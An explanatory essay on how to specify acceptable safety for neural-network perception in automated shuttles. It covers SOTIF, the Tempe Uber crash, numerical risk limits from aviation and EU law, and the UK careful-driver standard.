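# Specifying the safety of neural-network perception: acceptable-safety targets and the unknown operating environment

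## What a perception system does and why its safety is hard to specify

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Cameras deliver pixels, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. The perception system uses these data to produce an object list, which it updates many times a second. Each entry has a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", a position, a size and a velocity. A separate piece of software, the planner, uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this as a sense-plan-act loop. In the usual design the planner has no other information about the street, so if a person is missing from the list, it plans as if the road there were empty.

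The sensing step now generally relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Suppose an operator runs 100 driverless shuttles on fixed urban routes. Each shuttle runs 12 hours a day, all year, at up to 30 km/h, with nobody on board who could take over, and its neural pedestrian detector processes ten camera images a second. The fleet then drives 1,200 hours a day, or 438,000 hours a year, and the detectors process about 16 billion images a year. At this scale, a circumstance that comes up once in 100,000 hours of driving on these streets will occur about four times a year.

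### Errors, and when they matter

The detector can miss a pedestrian or report one who does not exist, a "ghost" object. Ghost objects have many physical causes; Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in camera images and manhole covers that cause spurious radar reflections. The detector can also find a real person but get the position, speed or class wrong, or report correct information too late.

None of these errors has a fixed cost. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 8.3 metres a second. Suppose that half a second passes between detection and braking, and that the shuttle then slows at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

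d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3²/(2 × 4) ≈ 13 metres.

If the detector misses a person standing in the road 30 metres ahead and detects her one second later, the shuttle still has about 22 metres in which to stop, and nobody will notice the error. If the same one-second delay begins when she is 18 metres away, the shuttle hits her at about 18 km/h.

Misclassifications also vary in how much harm they do. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, imagine a network that meets an unfamiliar road sign ordering drivers to stop. If the network overlooks the sign, the car may drive on into the junction. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car stops and the error does no harm. Braking suddenly for a ghost object on an empty street jolts the passengers, while doing the same on a motorway can cause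 a lorry to hit the car from behind.

This is why a detector's accuracy score is a poor guide to its safety. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, standard training gives every example equal weight: it minimises an average error over the data. Safety engineers weight each situation by how often it occurs and how badly it can end, roughly

risk = Σ (frequency of situation × chance of harm in it × severity of that harm).

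A network can improve on the average but get worse on this sum if it performs better on distant pedestrians and worse on near ones.

### The vocabulary of risk

The car industry's long-standing standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. It assumes that the function is safe when it works as intended. But a perception system can be free of such faults and still overlook a pedestrian in low sun. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses such cases in a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or technical limits of the equipment.

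ISO traces harm through a chain. A circumstance on the road activates a weakness in some component, the component's output is then wrong, and the wrong output may contribute to dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. The main terms, several of them taken from that standard, are these:

| Term | Meaning | In the shuttle fleet |
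|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm that arises from dangerous behaviour of the vehicle | A shuttle drives on towards a person in the road |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often shuttles injure people, and how badly |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all safety measures | The injuries still to expect once the makers have improved the detector and capped the speed |
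| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for which the makers specify the system | The mapped routes, at up to 30 km/h, without snow |
| Triggering condition | A circumstance that sets off a reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour | Low sun shining straight into the camera |
| Acceptance criterion | The statement of how much residual risk is tolerable | At most so many serious injuries per million hours |
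| Validation target | The test result that would show an acceptance criterion to be met | So many test hours without a missed pedestrian in the shuttle's path |

Acceptance criteria and validation targets are easy to confuse. A validation target applies to a test, so someone has to argue that meeting it is good evidence that the system meets the acceptance criterion, which applies to the real world. ISO notes that one criterion may need several targets.

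"Unreasonable" risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition gives no numerical limit, so the makers of the shuttle have to find out what those concepts are. Numerical limits have been proposed, but they have their own difficulties. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2023 analysis of the standard, points out that the residual risk must lie below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario may put particular road users at unreasonable risk. A shuttle fleet with an excellent overall record would therefore fail if its makers knew that the detector regularly missed people in wheelchairs.

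### Why nobody can write the specification down

Conventional safety engineering begins with a complete statement of what a component must do, then checks the component against it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses what that statement would be for recognising a pedestrian. The definition "a human being on foot" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a toddler on a parent's shoulders, and it doesn't tell a computer which pixels to look for. The paper cites evidence that rules capture people's everyday categories only partly, and that examples are also needed.

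A training set supplies examples, but it is a poor substitute for a specification because it is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs that the network will meet. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), concludes that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" and that the standard should relax its demand for a complete specification for functions of this type. Engineers turned to machine learning because they could not specify the task, so they have no complete specification to check the result against. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "no free lunch" effect, since the work saved in writing the specification is instead needed to show that the learned behaviour matches what people meant. In its example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks identical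 to a human, the network gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

The street is also hard to describe. A description of a junction's lanes, lights and traffic may be enough for a planner, but a camera-based detector also responds to illumination, texture and colour. Abrecht and colleagues argue that the combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels, so any written ODD is only a rough description. Streets also change after the ODD is written. When electric scooters arrived, many detection datasets contained none, and according to Abrecht and colleagues, a detector would generally have labelled the riders as pedestrians. This could matter a good deal for a shuttle, since a planner that assumes walking pace would miscalculate when a scooter will reach the kerb.

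Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do, much of it implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They trace the gap to three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system is too, and decisions are transferred from people to the machine. The third cause accounts for much of what engineers cannot look up. For example, a human bus driver who sees a child bouncing a ball on the pavement slows down, but for a driverless shuttle, engineers must decide before it operates how much it should slow and how close to the child it may pass. Traffic law offers little guidance on this because it has until now relied on drivers' judgement.

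People who build these systems report the same difficulty. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), the problems practitioners described included specifying edge cases, breaking vehicle-level requirements into smaller ones, writing specifications for data and its labels, and detecting when a vehicle has left its ODD. Interviews cannot establish whether better methods would resolve the difficulty, but it has persisted in deployment so far. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes several incidents with automated vehicles in the United States to the semantic gap, including some in which vehicles got stuck in unfinished concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency services.

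A shuttle has to judge where things will be in three seconds, so it matters whether the shape at the kerb is a person or a litter bin. For the narrower task of not driving into things, the shuttle need not know what they are, and "do not hit anything solid" is a far easier requirement to write than "recognise pedestrians".

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 copes with the missing specification by sorting scenarios in two ways: whether the makers know of them, and whether they lead the vehicle into hazardous behaviour. The result is four areas, here with examples from the shuttle:

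| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun blinds the camera on one eastbound stretch (area 2) | An adult crosses in daylight at a marked crossing |
| Unknown | A situation that defeats the detector and that nobody has thought of (area 3) | A situation that nobody has thought of and that the detector handles anyway |

The lower row cannot have concrete examples, because writing one down would move it to the upper row. Much SOTIF work consists of finding unknown hazardous scenarios and then changing the design, or restricting its use, until they are no longer hazardous.

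Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A hundred scenarios that each occur once a century may pose less risk than one blind spot at a school gate. The paper adds that the standard requires makers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, makers must show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria, which in practice calls for statistical testing.

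Even in known scenarios, a triggering condition and the presence of people can be correlated, so they may coincide more often than they would if independent. Suppose that 2% of the fleet's hours have low sun and 5% have children crossing near a stop. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of hours, or 438 hours a year. If the sun is low when school begins, they could coincide in as many as 2% of hours, or 8,760 hours a year, twenty times as many. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard requires makers to account for such dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low.

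The standard does not provide a measure of how large area 3 is. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that the standard lists 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk, but no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. They conclude that manufacturers have no clear point at which the residual risk is low enough for release.

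### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo sport utility vehicle (SUV), with an automated driving system (ADS) that it was still developing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

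Nothing had broken. The ADS recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the vehicle was within the limits that Uber had set: a mapped urban route, no more than 45 mph, any lighting, no heavy rain or snow. The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 350 feet (107 metres). Within the system's own limits on braking, a car at that speed could have stopped in roughly 40 metres. This is what the ADS made of her:

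| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
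| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The changes in classification would have mattered less if the software had used the classes differently. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It assigned pedestrians a likely goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

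The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited one second before braking. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for objects that weren't there. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the permitted braking, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

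The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at a phone instead of watching the road and intervening. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's own impaired crossing among the contributing factors. Calling the crash a failure of specification is therefore an interpretation, but the NTSB's evidence supports it. The evidence also shows that Uber already knew of this scenario. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers, but its software made no provision for them.

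After the crash, Uber changed the system's rules to let it predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point and to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the sensors had gathered enough data to save her, although Uber ran the simulation itself. The result does not isolate the effect of the new rules, because the software contained other changes too.

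## The case for a maximum rate of harm

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep residual risk below an acceptance criterion but gives no figure for it. The most direct way to set one is to choose a maximum rate of harm before testing the vehicle. For example, a town might decide that its driverless shuttles may cause at most one death per ten million hours of operation. The fleet of 100 shuttles runs 438,000 hours a year, so this limit allows 0.044 deaths a year, or about one every 23 years.

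A resident who thinks the limit allows too many deaths can object to it, which is hard to do with a phrase like "reasonably safe". The town can compare the limit with the record of its buses or with a rival manufacturer's offer. The shuttles' record can also show that they probably exceed the limit. If they run exactly at the limit and deaths occur independently, the chance of two or more deaths in a single year is about one in a thousand, so two deaths in the first year would be strong evidence that the fleet is less safe than its makers promised.

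The limit should be set before testing, because a manufacturer that picks its limit after seeing the results will tend to pick one that its vehicle meets. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure that prevents this. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then samples the network's behaviour over that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The network passes if the bound is no higher than the limit, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test against the same published figures. Levy and Perl note that the EU's AI Act and the US government's risk management framework both require acceptable risk without specifying a level. In their view, regulators rely instead on substitutes such as oversight logs and appointed officers.

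Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice to setting a speed limit. Society tolerates the crashes that still happen below the limit because people also want to get about. An authority that publishes a maximum failure probability makes the same sort of decision openly. Engineers can't derive that maximum from the system's behaviour, and Levy and Perl argue that the developer should not choose it.

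Their worked example is a camera for automatic emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They share out this allowance among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ (exposure to the condition × chance of failure in that condition) ≤ 10⁻⁹.

The example works through the procedure on paper, but no real system has gone through it. The units also differ, since the test measures how often the network misreads a disturbed image, while the limit is per hour. The shuttle's detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so the two rates could be far apart. Levy and Perl acknowledge a more basic weakness. If the authority describes the range of inputs badly, the certificate will show compliance with a flawed measure. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to include.

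### Where aviation's 10⁻⁹ comes from

Levy and Perl borrow their figure from aviation, whose safety record is the strongest argument for numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained the turn to formal analysis in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) by noting that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge a failure's effects from conventional analysis, tests and past experience.

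The European guidance document *AMJ 25.1309* gives the derivation. Problems with aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of serious accidents, or roughly one per ten million flight hours. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. But nobody can check a limit on the total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely. An equal share for each is

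10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a worse record, in which systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and presents the limit of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement. The two accounts give past rates that differ by a factor of four but reach the same limit. The limit can still be a good one, but it is a policy choice based on accident data and a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail.

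The guess matters when people apply the figure to cars. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the allowance for a single failure condition. Someone who applies it to all the deaths a shuttle may cause sets a limit a hundred times lower than aviation's limit for all system failures. They also count deaths, whereas aviation counts accidents.

In aviation, a low calculated probability of failure is not enough by itself. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a separate requirement about single failures. It also exempts some equipment from the probability analysis, including emergency lighting and the equipment that helps passengers leave the aircraft. The FAA says too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A pedestrian detector on a city street seems more like this equipment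 than like a hydraulic pump. Advocates of a limit can reply that road traffic, unlike evacuations, has a very large record of outcomes, so analysts can count how often buses hit people even if nobody can list the circumstances in which a shuttle might.

### Rules for deriving a number

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) names four principles behind acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. These principles give quite different answers for the same vehicle.

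"Globally at least as good", often known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to carry no more risk overall than the one it replaces. "Globally" allows trade-offs, so the shuttles may hit more cyclists than buses do if they hit sufficiently fewer pedestrians. A similar rule, positive risk balance, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. Neither rule sets the same limit everywhere, because the limit depends on the existing safety record. EUbusiness reports Eurostat figures for 2024 of 44 road deaths per million inhabitants across the EU, with 20 in Sweden and 78 in Romania. If people in the two countries travel about equally, a shuttle that just matches local traffic could be nearly four times as dangerous in Romania as in Sweden and still satisfy GAMAB in both.

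Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) avoids this dependence on the local record. It starts from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction of that rate. Suppose the baseline is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and one technology may add a twentieth of it, 10⁻⁵. If 50,000 people live and walk along the shuttle routes, the fleet may cause 0.5 deaths a year, eleven times what the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows. The result depends heavily on who counts as exposed. With 5,000 people, the allowance would be 0.05 deaths a year, almost the same as under the hourly limit.

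The fourth principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), uses numbers only as boundaries. Risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefits, and risk below a much lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. For an event that kills 12 people, the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM) suggests an upper limit of one in a thousand years (10⁻³ a year). This limit applies to societal risk, which is how often an event kills people, whoever they are. Individual risk is the danger to one particular person, such as someone who crosses the shuttle route twice a day.

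A maximum rate alone gives operators no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it. A shuttle operator who already meets 10⁻⁷, for example, would not have to fit a second lidar, even if it would halve the expected deaths at modest cost. Under ALARP, the operator would have to fit it. A regulator could combine the two by using the maximum rate as the upper boundary and applying ALARP below it.

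### The European footnote

European law now contains a figure for driverless vehicles, in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, including shuttles that carry passengers in a predefined area. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

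Annex II requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, existing accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology. The footnote on accident data gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion that a manufacturer could consider for market introduction, based on current data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

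The footnote does not include the calculation, but a rough check suggests that the figure is somewhat stricter than the average for all EU traffic, though of the same order of magnitude. With 44 deaths per million inhabitants a year, an average rate of 10⁻⁷ per vehicle-hour would require 440 vehicle-hours per inhabitant a year, or about 72 minutes a day. Actual use is probably lower, which would make the actual death rate per vehicle-hour higher than 10⁻⁷.

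Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the footnote is "merely one example" of how to use accident data. They read it as counting the deaths of all road users in a crash, per hour of vehicle operation. On this reading, the death of a motorcyclist who runs into a stationary shuttle counts against the shuttle, just as such deaths are included in the accident data for human drivers.

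Under the regulation, manufacturers are to consider careful drivers and the state of the art, but Ciuffo and colleagues also point out that the aggregate accident data behind the figure don't separate careful drivers from the rest, or show which crashes modern technology would have prevented. Data on fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful driving. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by choosing a more ambitious threshold, and that it may be good practice to make the threshold stricter over time. A shuttle that only just meets 10⁻⁷ might therefore be only as safe as the average of a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

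Manufacturers may use another metric and method if they can show that these lead to no unreasonable risk compared with similar services. Ciuffo and colleagues mention deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip, injury rates and collision rates, and they also accept qualitative criteria. This flexibility is justified because a figure for all European traffic is of little use for judging a shuttle that never exceeds 30 km/h, and detailed data on comparable services may not exist. However, it makes safety figures less comparable. Suppose a shuttle averages 15 km/h and a taxi 30 km/h, and both cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The shuttle then causes twice as many deaths per kilometre as the taxi.

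The footnote is still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, changed several definitions, amended Annex III and added a new annex on automated valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so the footnote remains in the consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

### Fleet size

A limit per hour allows more deaths as the number of vehicles grows. If each shuttle runs 4,380 hours a year, the two best-known figures allow the following:

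| Fleet | Hours a year | Deaths a year at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Deaths a year at 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 438,000 | 0.044 (one in 23 years) | 0.00044 (one in about 2,300 years) |
| 1,500 | 6.6 million | 0.66 (two in three years) | 0.0066 (one in about 150 years) |
| 100,000 | 438 million | 44 | 0.44 (one in about 2.3 years) |

The middle row corresponds to the EU's small-series cap, which limits most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year. The Commission made it possible to lift the cap for valet parking in 2026 and called this a start, so the bottom row may become relevant.

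Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025) makes this objection to all the established rules. If 100,000 cars each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours, they accumulate 100 million hours of use. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ critical events per hour, the expected number of events is 0.1, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. According to Fraunhofer, mature safety-critical systems in cars do better than this in practice.

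An alternative principle, called "effectively no fleet incidents", requires the manufacturer to make critical events so unlikely that none is expected across the whole fleet during the life of the product. The manufacturer preferably counts violations of safety goals, meaning dangerous behaviour by the vehicle whether or not anyone is hurt, rather than deaths. Less critical violations count for less. One option is to weight them by the four integrity levels of ISO 26262, with each level counting a tenth as much as the one above. The weights generally rest on expert judgement, and Fraunhofer warns that the method may be unusable where no reasonable judgement is possible.

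Suppose that "not expected" means a chance of at most one in ten over ten years. Each of the 100 shuttles would then have to stay below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ critical events per hour. In a fleet of 100,000 identical shuttles, the limit for each would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is a thousand times stricter.

Aviation has reasoned this way all along. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains that under the European rules an "extremely improbable" failure is one not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. For 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 0.06 expected events, which fits that description. For 100,000 shuttles over ten years, the same rate gives more than four expected events, so it no longer fits when applied to a road fleet of that size.

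Defenders of a rate per hour can answer that a larger fleet also replaces more human driving. If 100,000 shuttles kill 44 people a year where the drivers they replaced would have killed 60, a rule that allowed almost no incidents would keep the shuttles off the road, and 16 more people would die each year. This reply is convincing for a vehicle that takes over the whole driving task, because any vehicle in traffic will have some crashes, however well it drives. It is less convincing for an assistance function that occasionally brakes for no reason, because that adds a new danger.

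The reply also assumes that each new vehicle replaces one old vehicle. Ciuffo and colleagues match driverless shuttles with buses. If a town replaces one large bus with five small shuttles, and each shuttle is allowed the bus's rate of deaths per hour, the permitted number of deaths rises fivefold while the same number of people travel. A rate per passenger-kilometre would remove this effect for passengers, but pedestrians would still encounter five vehicles instead of one.

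### Who bears the risk

An average can also hide risk that is concentrated in one group. Suppose that the shuttles cause 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, half the indicative limit, and that wheelchair users make up 1% of the people who cross in front of them but half of those killed. Wheelchair users' risk of death per crossing is then 99 times that of everyone else, yet the fleet still meets the limit.

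Ciuffo and colleagues similarly warn that residual risks tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions, and that judging them only by their sum can lead to wrong conclusions. In a doctoral dissertation on driverless lorries, *Freigabeargumentation hochautomatisierter Nutzfahrzeuge im Vergleich zum menschlichen Fahrer*, Plaum (2025) concludes that a manufacturer needs criteria for both aggregate behaviour and behaviour in particular scenarios, and that only the two together allow a full comparison with a human driver.

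The EU regulation already contains rules of the second kind. The vehicle must not prioritise the lives of people inside it over those of people outside. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Requirements like these limit what an average can hide. A regulator could go further and set a separate maximum rate for wheelchair users, children or cyclists. The objection therefore counts against using only one number, but not against numerical limits in general. But each additional limit would have to be checked against fewer events. If the whole fleet may cause one death in 23 years, the town would need centuries to learn from deaths alone whether the shuttles had met a limit for 1% of pedestrians. It is also doubtful whether anyone can demonstrate rates this low before deployment.

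### Who sets the number

The case for a public limit depends on someone other than the manufacturer choosing it. The EU regulation lets the manufacturer choose, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this when the regulation was a draft. ETSC accepted that approval authorities would assess the manufacturer's criteria, but argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels as a matter of principle and that manufacturers should have to show that they comply.

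ETSC also asked for different criteria, based on recent accident data for the particular area and service, because a limit based on decades-old national averages for all kinds of vehicle could allow a car park to become more dangerous than it is now. It wanted the required level to be better than current performance, to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to become stricter over time in line with the EU's aim of eliminating road deaths by 2050. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so counting them would make it possible to detect sooner that a fleet was falling short.

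The Commission kept the manufacturer in charge of setting its own safety criterion. One defence is that the manufacturer knows the ODD best and that regulators lack the data to set a sensible figure for every service. The guidance supports the second point: Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently detailed data may not yet be available. But the same lack of data makes it hard for an authority to tell whether the manufacturer's criterion is strict enough. Two authorities could approve similar shuttles against different criteria, and residents would have no common figure for comparing them.

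The 2026 amendment moves slightly towards ETSC's position. For valet parking, the approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, but the manufacturer still defines the tolerable rate of harm. By contrast, draft global rules being negotiated at the United Nations rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a March 2026 session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

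## The case for the careful human driver as the standard

British law already judges drivers by a standard that contains no number. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Courts apply this standard to icy bends, loose dogs and broken traffic lights, although Parliament listed none of these. Great Britain has written the same standard into its law on driverless vehicles, and a UN regulation that should take effect in early 2027 uses it too.

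For perception, the main advantage of the careful-driver standard is that nobody has to list the situations in advance. Suppose that a child in a dragon costume crawls across the shuttle's route. The makers probably wrote no requirement for this, and a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour can't be used to judge a single encounter. But a driving examiner can watch the recording and decide whether the shuttle slowed as a careful driver would have. An authority can make that judgement after one near miss, without waiting years for enough deaths to estimate a rate.

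People also accept this level of risk from one another. Pedestrians rely on drivers to be careful, and know that even careful drivers sometimes hit people. If a shuttle drives as well as a careful human, it is hard to see why pedestrians should object to it more. The head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the record of human drivers.

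That complaint also suggests that the public does not automatically accept from machines what it accepts from people. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) refers to a public demand for greater reassurance about driverless vehicles. This demand may be rational, because a bus driver can go to prison for a crash or be hurt in it, and pedestrians may reasonably count on both risks to make the driver careful.

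### Average, careful or blameless

"As safe as a human" can mean several things. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three versions during a four-year review. The UK government's consultation paper on draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes them. To compare them, suppose that drivers on the shuttle routes seriously injure 10 people per million hours on average, and that careful drivers injure 4, 3 of them through someone else's fault.

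| Version | What the shuttle fleet may do in a year (438,000 hours) |
|---|---|
| Safer overall than the average human driver | Seriously injure fewer than 4.4 people |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | Seriously injure at most 1.8 people |
| As safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accident | Cause no injuries through its own fault; no limit on the rest |

Comparison with the average driver, a form of positive risk balance, is the easiest human-driver standard to check against crash statistics. But drunk and distracted drivers lower the average, so a shuttle only slightly safer than average would still drive worse than people do on most journeys.

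A shuttle could comply with the no-fault version, which sounds stricter, and still injure many people by reacting slowly to their mistakes. Waymo, the US driverless-taxi company, simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one that had to respond. A standard that covered only fault would not count the crashes avoided in the responding role. It would also handle the Tempe crash badly, because the pedestrian was partly at fault but a driver watching the road would probably have avoided her.

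The Law Commissions' respondents all agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two versions of such a standard. It requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that their use will make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

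A fleet can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Even very careful shuttles would add to injuries if their passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that runs anyway. A fleet slightly worse than a careful driver could still make the roads safer if it mainly replaced drunk drivers.

### Ten principles and no number

The government published its draft Statement of Safety Principles on 17 June 2026. Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. According to the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

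1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
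10. take account of the territory in which they operate.

The third principle matters most for the shuttle's detector. It calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" but gives no distance, delay or rate of missed pedestrians.

The government chose behaviours partly because people think about driving in those terms. In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, members of the public readily described careful driving as anticipating hazards or choosing a suitable speed, and seldom as a collision rate. Examiners can also test behaviour before a vehicle goes into service. Two British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles in commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

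Some participants in the government's research wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of drivers. The government gave three reasons for not setting one. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. There is no sound benchmark, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

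A rough calculation supports the point about small fleets. Suppose the shuttles average 15 km/h and human drivers in the area have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's benchmark for the US cities where it operates. At that speed, the fleet would cover about 4.1 million miles a year, and human drivers would have an average of 0.86 such crashes over the same distance. A first year without a serious-injury crash would be weak evidence that the shuttles were safer, because human drivers would have a 42% chance of the same result. The shuttles would need about three and a half years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they had a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers.

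However, these reasons mainly count against a numerical test at authorisation. The Act also requires ministers to assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year, when collision figures will be available. Once fleets are large enough, that review could use a numerical target, and the public could then see whether the Act's aims had been met. The draft currently requires an annual judgement on those aims but sets no figure to judge them by.

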